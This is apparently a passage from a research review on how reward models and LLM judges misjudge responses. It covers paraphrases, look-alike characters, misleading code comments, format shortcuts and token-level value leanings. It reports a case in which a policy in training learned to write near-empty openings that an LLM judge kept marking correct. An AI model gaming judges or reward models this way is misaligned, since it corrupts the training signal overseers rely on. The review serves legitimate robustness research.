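| Skywork-o1 process model, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution on its coherence and make little use of the problem statement. The results only partly support this. In the first two rows, selection adds at most three points even with the question, so removing the question could not reduce the benefit by much. With the Llama outcome model, selection adds about ten points with the question and about seven without it, a loss of about three-tenths of the benefit, which is more than a minor effect.

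The order of the solutions changed more than these averages suggest. Xu and colleagues compared the smaller Skywork model's rankings with and without the question. The rank correlation was higher than after their other edits, but did not rise much above 0.6 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. One likely reason is that many solutions were correct and had nearly equal scores, so small changes in score could reorder them without changing whether the top-ranked solution was correct.

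A simpler explanation for why the question seems to matter so little is also possible, because mathematical solutions often repeat it. In Xu and colleagues' example, the solution begins by restating the task, which is to find the number of positive whole-number divisors of 196, so deleting the question removes hardly any information. The last column fits this explanation. When the question didn't match the solution, the Llama models' choices were worse than no selection at all, which could not happen if the question had no effect on their scores.

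The findings are a weak guide for chat. A short answer such as "Dolphin and shark." doesn't show whether the user asked for two animals or five, so the reward model has to get that from the prompt. A model trained on preferences may therefore depend on the prompt more than these mathematics models do.

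## Rewrites that keep the meaning but change the score

Researchers can also rewrite the responses themselves. If a paraphrase or a few typing errors change which response scores higher, the score depends on the wording as well as the meaning. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench to measure this, and the appended handles and phrases in the previous section also come from it.

### How reWordBench works

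reWordBench starts from pairs in RewardBench and applies 28 transformations to them. Nine are fixed templates, such as adding a space on each side of every punctuation mark. Ten imitate the noise in ordinary text, and include typing errors, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The other nine apply only to code, mathematics or requests that a chatbot should refuse. Most transformations change the prompt and both responses together. Wu and colleagues didn't tune any of them against a reward model, and they expect that tuned edits would do more damage.

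The benchmark compares ranking accuracy before and after each transformation, because a rewrite may legitimately lower the scores of both responses. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of the prompt and of both responses lowered no model's accuracy by more than two points.

### Small edits and large losses

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the ten models. The typing errors replace a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard in 30 percent of words. Look-alike characters come from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". In the last column, the comment "# bad" follows every line of Python code in both responses.

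| Reward model | Spaces around punctuation | Paraphrase | Typing errors | Look-alike characters | "# bad" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −1 | −16 | −4 | −32 | 0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −1 | −11 | 0 | −25 | +3 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | −1 | −10 | +6 | −20 | +22 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | −1 | −8 | −7 | −35 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −2 | −15 | −17 | −20 | −20 |
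| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | −1 | −10 | −2 | −32 | 0 |

Replacing letters with look-alike characters lowered accuracy the most, although human readers can't see the change. These six models scored only 53 to 63 percent, not far above guessing. The tokenizer treats a Cyrillic letter as a different character from the Latin letter it resembles, so a common word such as "ocean" breaks into unusual pieces, and the network probably loses much of the content.

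Code comments can cause a different kind of failure. Another test put "# bad" after each line of the better response and "# good" after each line of the worse one, which doesn't change what the code does. Accuracy fell from 96 to 10 percent for GRM-Llama3.2-3B, and seven of the other nine models also ended below 50 percent. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so at 10 percent GRM-Llama3.2-3B must have followed the comments almost every time. Its accuracy fell only six points when both responses carried "# bad", so clutter explains little of the drop.

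In another coding test, Wu and colleagues added the wrong code after the right code in one response, and the right code after the wrong code in the other. Every Python sample in this set ends with a return statement, and nothing after that statement runs, so only the code that came first had any effect. Accuracy fell from 93 to 15 percent for Skywork's Llama model and from 86 to 13 percent for URM, so both usually gave the higher score to the response in which the correct code came last. This may be another case of the end of a text having too much influence on the score. But several other models fell only to roughly 50 percent, which is what guessing would give, and a generative model, Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B, still ranked 81 percent of the pairs correctly.

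The models have different weaknesses. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the unedited pairs lost its lead on 18 of the 28 transformations, so a model's high rank on RewardBench is a poor predictor of its accuracy on rewritten pairs.

Ordinary language models have the same weakness. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve cases in which a harmless edit to a multiple-choice science question changed a model's answer from right to wrong, even though the answer choices stayed the same. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

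### The answer-format artifact

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that checked only for the box could rank every pair correctly. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the rest of each solution unchanged.

| Reward model | Original format | Formats swapped |
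|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (generative) | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 97% | 83% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B (generative) | 84% | 79% |

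Removing the box from correct solutions lowered their raw scores, and adding one to wrong solutions raised theirs, which is consistent with a preference for boxes.

A simplified calculation shows how a regularity like this can become a rule in the model. Suppose that being correct adds a to the margin and having the box adds f. Then

original margin = a + f

swapped margin = a − f

If a model trains on pairs in which the right answer always has the box, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum a + f, so a small a with a large f gives the same loss as a large a with a small f. The loss pushes both terms up equally, and hardly at all once the sum is large. A network can detect a box far more easily than a mistake in algebra, so f is likely to grow first.

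If f = 1.0, the swap reduces the margin on an easy problem with a = 1.5 from 2.5 to 0.5, and the model still ranks the right solution higher. On a hard problem with a = 0.4, the margin falls from 1.4 to −0.6, so the model ranks the wrong solution higher, and the probability it assigns to the right one falls from 0.80 to 0.35. For Skywork's Llama model, the format outweighed the mathematics in at least a fifth of the pairs. Without a format cue, its accuracy would presumably be between 73 and 95 percent.

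Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) describes it as reliance on correlations that predict the label in the training data but don't match the intended task, and lists length, formatting and confidence markers among the usual shortcuts in reward models.

The swap shows that a model uses the format, but not where it learned to do so. Wu and colleagues found the regularity in a test set and didn't trace it to any model's training data. InternLM2 performed as well after the swap as before, so a model can do well on these pairs without the shortcut.

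### Planted and natural format preferences

When researchers plant a pattern in the training data, they know where a reward model's preference for it came from. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had one of these features and the rejected response was the same text without it. After training, they tested each reward model on 200 pairs per feature, identical except for that feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature scored higher. For a model with no preference, this would be 50 percent.

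| Biased pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Here 0.7 percent of the data is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, sampling error is around 3.5 points, so the first step for bold text could be due to chance, but the larger changes could not.

These few pairs are enough because Zhang and colleagues made the two responses in each pair differ only in the feature, so the model can lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding the feature. They had also deleted the counterexamples from the rest of the data. In an ordinary dataset, some rejected responses would contain lists, and the model would probably need more examples to learn a planted preference.

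Slight imbalances in ordinary datasets can also have a large effect. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B is a public reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often various features appear in those pairs and tested the finished model in the same way.

| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Version with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
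| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, the model favors the feature if it is more common among preferred responses and disfavors it if it is less common. The model's preference is far more lopsided than the data, partly because the test counts only which response scores higher. If two responses are otherwise identical, a bonus of 0.01 for bold text gives the same result as a bonus of 3. The 95.5 percent therefore means that the model favors bold text consistently, but the bonus could still be small.

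Zephyr, a model with an implicit reward, does not fit the pattern. It favored exclamation marks in 72 percent of pairs, which Zhang and colleagues call consistent with its training data. But they counted slightly fewer exclamation marks among the preferred responses in that data (22.5 percent) than among the rejected ones (24.0 percent). Zephyr also had no preference about lists, although they are clearly more common among the preferred responses. Some format preferences must therefore have another source, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

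### Traces of how a dataset was made

A reward model can also pick up traces of how researchers collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. For each pair they calculated

memorization = probability of the human choice if the pair was in training − probability of the human choice if it was not

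If the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 otherwise, memorization is 0.5. Memorization is close to zero for a pair that the model ranks confidently and correctly either way. Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a second network to predict these values from 84 features of the responses and from facts about the users and conversations, and looked at which inputs mattered most.

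In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, one of the strongest predictors was which chatbot had written each response. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have recognized the chatbots by their style. Style is a useful clue as long as the better chatbot writes the better answer. When a user preferred the weaker chatbot's answer, the reward model did much worse on pairs it had not seen in training.

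In the second dataset, Community, all the responses to a given message came from the same chatbot, so knowing which chatbot wrote them couldn't help the reward model. The model did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which doesn't indicate how good a new response is, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized something about that group.

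The reward models also relied on length. They generalized easily to pairs where the longer response won, but had to memorize the exceptions, such as cases where a user preferred a one-word response. Memorized exceptions don't help with a new prompt, so the models favor the longer response.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorized many pairs in which the user had a strong preference. They see this as wasted capacity, because such pairs should be easy to rank by general rules. For PRISM, however, their training loss took preference strength into account, which could explain part of the effect there.

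These are associations between features and behavior, and Verhoeven and colleagues don't claim they are causal. The main models had only about a billion parameters, though a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The individual estimates are also noisy because each pair had five held-out runs.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact tokens

The design of a reward model affects how it reacts to a paraphrase, even when the data are the same. Razin and colleagues worked out what one training step does to the score of a response that isn't in the training data. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer. For a linear head, a step on a preferred response with hidden state h⁺ and a rejected response with hidden state h⁻ changes the score of the other response by

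Δr = η · g · h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h is that response's hidden state, η is the learning rate, and g is one minus the probability the model gives to the human choice. The words of the response affect the update only through h. If a paraphrase of the preferred response has a similar hidden state, its score also rises, even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in a response, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position must add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more probable at the start of an answer, "Sure" may become less probable, although it means the same thing. In the equation for implicit rewards, each pair of tokens from the two responses has a coefficient, which is positive when the tokens are identical and tends to be negative when they are different tokens that could fill the same place. Training can therefore lower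 the score of a paraphrase of a preferred response.

Razin and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, along with four responses that agreed, which counted as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the linear heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit rewards had nearly reversed the intended rule for the new wording.

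That experiment used very few distinct responses, so a model could easily learn the words instead of the meaning. The gap was smaller for models trained on UltraFeedback. The accuracies are averages over six base models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
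| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Linear heads also lost almost nine points on reworded text. They did better than implicit rewards there but worse on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that to future work.

They also trained both kinds on a mathematics dataset and tested them on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which they count as familiar problems in new wording. The linear heads reached 98.8 percent and the implicit rewards 51.5 percent. But every right answer in these pairs has a box. If the heads had learned to favor boxes, some of their lead would come from the format, and only a swap like the one in reWordBench could rule that out.

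### Near-empty answers

Generative reward models can also approve a response with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. The policy was being trained to solve problems, and an LLM judge compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy learned to write only openings of fewer than 30 tokens that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

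Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. Every yes verdict was a mistake. The table gives the average share of yes verdicts across all tests and the highest share in any one test.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
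| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

This problem did not show up in comparisons with human verdicts on ordinary responses. On a sample of 500, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The question in the judge's prompt seems to be part of the cause. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6 percent to zero. A capable judge may solve the problem itself and, because its own solution matches the reference, mark the response correct without properly checking it. But on a set of broader reasoning questions, the average fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable, lowering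 the overall average for the 72-billion-parameter model but raising it from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers. The test responses were not among those sentences, so the model had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. The newest general-purpose judge in the study was Claude 4 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for the much stronger models available in late 2026.

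### When a rewrite really lowers quality

A rewritten response is harder to judge than a single punctuation mark, which is clearly a bad answer. Some rewrites make a text worse, so a change in score isn't always a mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their imitations of ordinary noise don't always preserve the meaning. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark." into "Dolphin in Shark." One of their ciphers moves each letter two places along the alphabet, but the accompanying instruction describes a shift of 13. GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92 to 19 percent on that test, and a careful human might have struggled too.

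Comparing rankings solves the problem only if an edit harms both responses equally. One misheard word spoils much of a three-word answer but hardly matters in a long one, so a short answer that was better before the edit may not be better after it.

The same capable language model paraphrased both responses in each pair, and it may have fixed clumsy wording in the worse one. If people had preferred the other response for its style, the original label might no longer be right. Some of the 8 to 16 points that the models in the table lost to paraphrasing could therefore come from wrong labels rather than scoring errors.

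The paraphrases in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* need even more caution. Its method finds the words that affect the score most, uses GPT-4o to replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeats this until the ranking flips. In one example, a user writes that getting drunk makes them feel better. The better response begins with a gentle remark that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down. After the rewrite, it begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". Some readers would like this version less, though perhaps still more than the rival response, in which the assistant is pleased that the user enjoys drinking. Because the search continues until it succeeds, it can show that such rewrites exist but not how common they are.

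The objection applies less to the largest losses. Swapping in look-alike characters doesn't visibly change the text. Moving a box can't make a wrong answer right, and a false comment in a program may annoy a programmer but doesn't stop the code from working. Even for paraphrases, training a reward model on reworded text recovers some of the lost accuracy, so the rewrites can't have erased every difference in quality. Researchers would have to ask people to compare the rewritten pairs to find out how much of the remaining loss is fair, and Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks.

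## Scores for every one-word answer, and the influence of the base model

Paraphrases and format swaps test only the edits that a researcher thought of. If responses are limited to a single token, a program can score every possible response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models. The highest-scoring responses differed even between two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. A follow-up study traced part of the difference to the base models.

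### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues paired the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in a model's vocabulary and sorted the tokens by score. This took about 128,000 scores for each model built from Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each built from Gemma 2. Besides English words, the vocabularies contain word fragments, words from other languages, pieces of code, emoji and control tokens. "Love" alone has several entries, because capitalizing it or adding a leading space makes a different token. Scoring every two-token answer would have taken more than 16 billion runs for a single Llama model, so they limited the full search to single tokens.

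All the answers share a prompt, so the free constant c(x) is the same for each of them and cancels in comparisons within one model. Christian and colleagues compare different models by their rankings rather than their raw scores, because the average score over the tokens that all ten models share was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another.

Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters. Six started from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2. Several of them also appear in the reWordBench results above. The table shows some of the extreme scores for two models from the same developer.

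| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "Wonder" (4.19) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "imagination" (2.84) |
| Among the lowest | Words for murder and sexual violence, slurs, "Hitler" (−9.56), "ransomware" (−9.38) | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

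The writer John Koenig coined the word "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.

Both models rank sensible answers highest, but one prefers "love" and the other prefers "freedom". Neither answer is wrong, and a difference in quality doesn't explain why the models disagree. The preference data can't explain it either, because both models share the same data.

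The two lists differ even more at the bottom. Christian and colleagues see traces of training for harmlessness in the Gemma-based model's list, and of training for helpfulness in the other, where broken code comes last. Such training can't fully explain the difference, again because the two models had the same preference data.

### Words that name groups of people

"Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, below almost every meaningless piece of code. "Blacks" was near the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear in the training data mostly in hateful or unsafe responses, which raters rejected, and that the models learned to give the words themselves low scores. Earlier hate-speech detectors similarly flagged harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims or mosques. Christian and colleagues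 couldn't confirm their explanation because the reward models' developers document their training data poorly.

They also scored the words as answers to a second question, which asked for the worst thing ever, and added each word's two scores together. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, most of the twenty lowest totals belonged to names of ethnic, national or religious groups or of sexual orientations. "Jews" had the lowest total, but "Germans" and "whites" were also among the twenty. A model biased against a group would presumably give its name a high score as the worst thing ever. Low scores on both questions look more like a penalty for naming any group at all.

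Such a penalty is defensible for these two questions, since no group of people is a good answer to either. It would be harmful if it carried over to ordinary text, though, because a policy could then earn more reward by not mentioning these groups. Christian and colleagues call this linguistic erasure.

### "Greatest", "best" and "worst"

The second question was part of a framing test that replaced "greatest" with "best" or "worst" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. "Best" gave nearly the same results as "greatest". With "worst", words with negative meanings moved up, as they should.

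If a model treated "worst" as the exact reverse of "best", a word would lose under one question whatever it gained under the other, and

score under "best" + score under "worst"

would be the same for every word. (The free constant may differ between the two prompts, but it shifts every word's total by the same amount.) The totals in fact varied widely. "Sonder" scored well under both questions, and so did noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible". Many code fragments scored badly under both.

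Most of this is reasonable. "Depends" is a fair reply to either question, and a code fragment answers neither. A good score has to reflect at least whether the word is a sensible answer and whether it is positive or negative, as the question requires. Subtracting a word's score on one question from its score on the other isolates the second factor. The differences range from words like "happiness", "joy" and, for two models, "pizza" at one end to "war", "cancer" and "death" at the other. The high scores for "sonder" are harder to defend, since noticing that strangers have rich lives is not a plausible answer for the worst thing ever.

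Christian and colleagues also used a list of words that people had rated for emotional value from −5 to 5. With the "greatest" prompt, scores rose with this rating, and in eight of the ten models they rose faster among positive words than among negative ones. With the "worst" prompt, the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five showed this individually.

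Christian and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people chose between two vacations, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other unremarkable. People tended to pick the first both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues therefore worry that asking raters for the better response makes reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. But the Bradley–Terry loss treats "A is better" and "B is worse" as the same label. The wording of the question could matter only if it changed which response raters picked, and nobody in this study trained a reward model on both kinds of label.

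### Frequent words

More common words tended to get higher scores. Christian and colleagues measured this with word frequencies from a large collection of British English, then repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional value. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect in favor of common words.

| Question | Frequency alone | Allowing for emotional value |
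|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst" | 7 | 8 |

Positive words are more common in English, which seems to explain much of the effect under "best" but can't explain the effect under "worst", where positive words are bad answers.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the base model, which learned in pretraining how common each word is. If so, the influence is indirect, because "The" and "A" are among the words that Gemma's language models are most likely to start an answer with, but neither ranks near the top of the reward models' lists.

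A reward model could also learn to favor common words from its preference data, whatever its base model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of LLM judges, cites research which found that human preference data favor familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. The paper also notes that text to which a language model assigns very low probability is often defective, so some preference for the familiar may be justified. The word frequencies alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

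### Human rankings and longer answers

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to a question asking for the single greatest thing, person or concept ever.

The models' rankings agreed moderately with one another and with those of the website's visitors. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78 percent. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black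 people" was around 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st for the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

The visitors weren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and their question didn't mention greatness. These factors may explain some of the gap between models and people. They don't explain why the models' scores differ from each other, since all ten models scored the same items for the same question.

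For longer answers, Christian and colleagues optimized the score by swapping tokens one at a time to raise or lower it. The results broadly resembled those for single tokens. Strings of code scored low whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, and statements that the matter is subjective scored high. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, so they are weak evidence of how the model scores normal sentences.

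### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that the base model matters, but the first study had only weak statistical evidence for this. The base model alone explained about 27 percent of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. When the analysis also included each model's RewardBench rank, that rank explained far more, and the base model added little. The effects of base model and RewardBench rank were hard to separate because the Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3, 5 and 31 on RewardBench, while all the Llama-based ones ranked between 10 and 20.

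In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the influence of the base model directly, using two categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each category.

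The team wrote 54 versions of the question by varying the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They then ranked the dictionary's words with the same ten reward models.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect.

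On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher for both questions, which suggests a preference for the words rather than for loyalty itself. It is reasonable to describe the difference for agency and communion as one of values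 because it did reverse.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that each language model assigns to 82 nouns from the dictionary as the answer. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did and communion words lower, and both differences reversed for answers naming the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

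They then looked for the largest differences between the two language models without choosing words in advance. An implicit reward, as described earlier, compares a response's probability after tuning with its probability before. The same formula works for any two language models. Applied to Gemma and Llama, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through tuning. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, this reward is proportional to ln q − ln p, apart from a constant.

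Used directly, the formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.6 under Gemma and 0.2 under Llama. The difference in logarithms is −1.10, and the score is 0.4 × −1.10 = −0.44. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² has a much larger difference in logarithms, −9.2, but its score is practically zero.

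To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they used it to compare the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top.

For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token out of about 85,500 was "Freedom". "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting marker. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models, with Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. Instruction-tuned models have already been through preference training at Meta or Google, so these 21 comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The evidence for that effect comes from the two small pretrained models.

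These results show the same pattern in the language models and the reward models, but not how the pattern passes from one to the other. An ordinary reward model replaces the layer that computes word probabilities with a scoring head, so any influence from the base model has to pass through the hidden states. Razin and colleagues' formula in the previous section suggests how this could happen, because in it the effect of a training step on an unseen response depends on that response's hidden state. Preference data seldom compare "freedom" with "love", so the scores of these words probably change mostly as a side effect of training on other text. The size of that side effect depends on how the base model represents each word, so the same data could produce different scores with two different base models.

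### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained them in pairs, one from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and one from that of Gemma 2 2B, with the same data, loss and training settings within each pair. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork. Other pairs were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

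The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models appeared again. In the Skywork pair, it was widest at the first saved checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, and narrowed over the next few checkpoints. The Llama-based model came to score words such as "families" and "compromises" higher, and the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained between them.

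The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. Largely removing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That is more than the entire Skywork set, which several highly ranked reward models have used.

The figure doesn't hold in general. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and remained after 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset. The two GRM models from the start of this section also had a large gap, although their developer trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may preserve its leanings too.

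Their training method could have a similar effect. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove the difference with less data, or leave it in place, and these experiments can't show which.

Developers usually choose a base model for accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 started from a Llama 3 model. It also found that switching to the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3 to 14 percent. If reward models also inherit leanings from their base models, many of the leading reward models at that time shared the same leanings, and a developer who switched base models for accuracy would have changed those leanings unintentionally.

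### Do one-word answers tell us anything about ordinary responses?

Reward models learn mostly from responses of a paragraph or more, so the training loss does little to determine the score of a single word. The same problem came up with unfinished responses.

The objection is strongest for the tokens at the bottom of the lists. No policy would answer the question with ".assertFalse", so it makes no practical difference whether that token scores −11.4 or −10.7. The objection is weaker for "love" and "freedom", because the prompt asks for one word and either is a complete and suitable answer. A policy trained on this question would learn to give whichever scored higher.

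Christian and colleagues reply that their results held across 54 prompts and that longer sequences showed similar patterns. But all the prompts are variations on two questions, and an optimizer generated the longer sequences, which look even less like ordinary responses than single words do.

An experiment with full-length responses provides better evidence. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 ordinary prompts. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and for Tulu, a family derived from Llama. Differences in quality can't explain this, because every reward model ranked the same responses. The effect also remained when reward models were separated by training data. However, it was slight, and it concerns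 which model's writing a reward model prefers rather than which values it prefers.

Fein and colleagues studied a related effect in the same five reward models that they tested for confidence and sycophancy. They measured how typical a response is of a particular language model:

typicality = log-probability per byte under that model − median log-probability per byte under nine other models

A positive value means that the model predicts the response better than the others do. Fein and colleagues used ten language models to compute this value for 4,800 responses to real user prompts, then correlated it with the reward models' scores. For each reward model, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

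| Reward model | Correlation with typicality of its own base model | Of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Most negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.18 | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

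All five reward models, including those built from Llama and DeBERTa, scored responses higher if they were typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If reward models simply favored text like that of their own base model, the highest values would be in the first column, and they aren't. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data, which would be a dataset artifact like those in the previous section.

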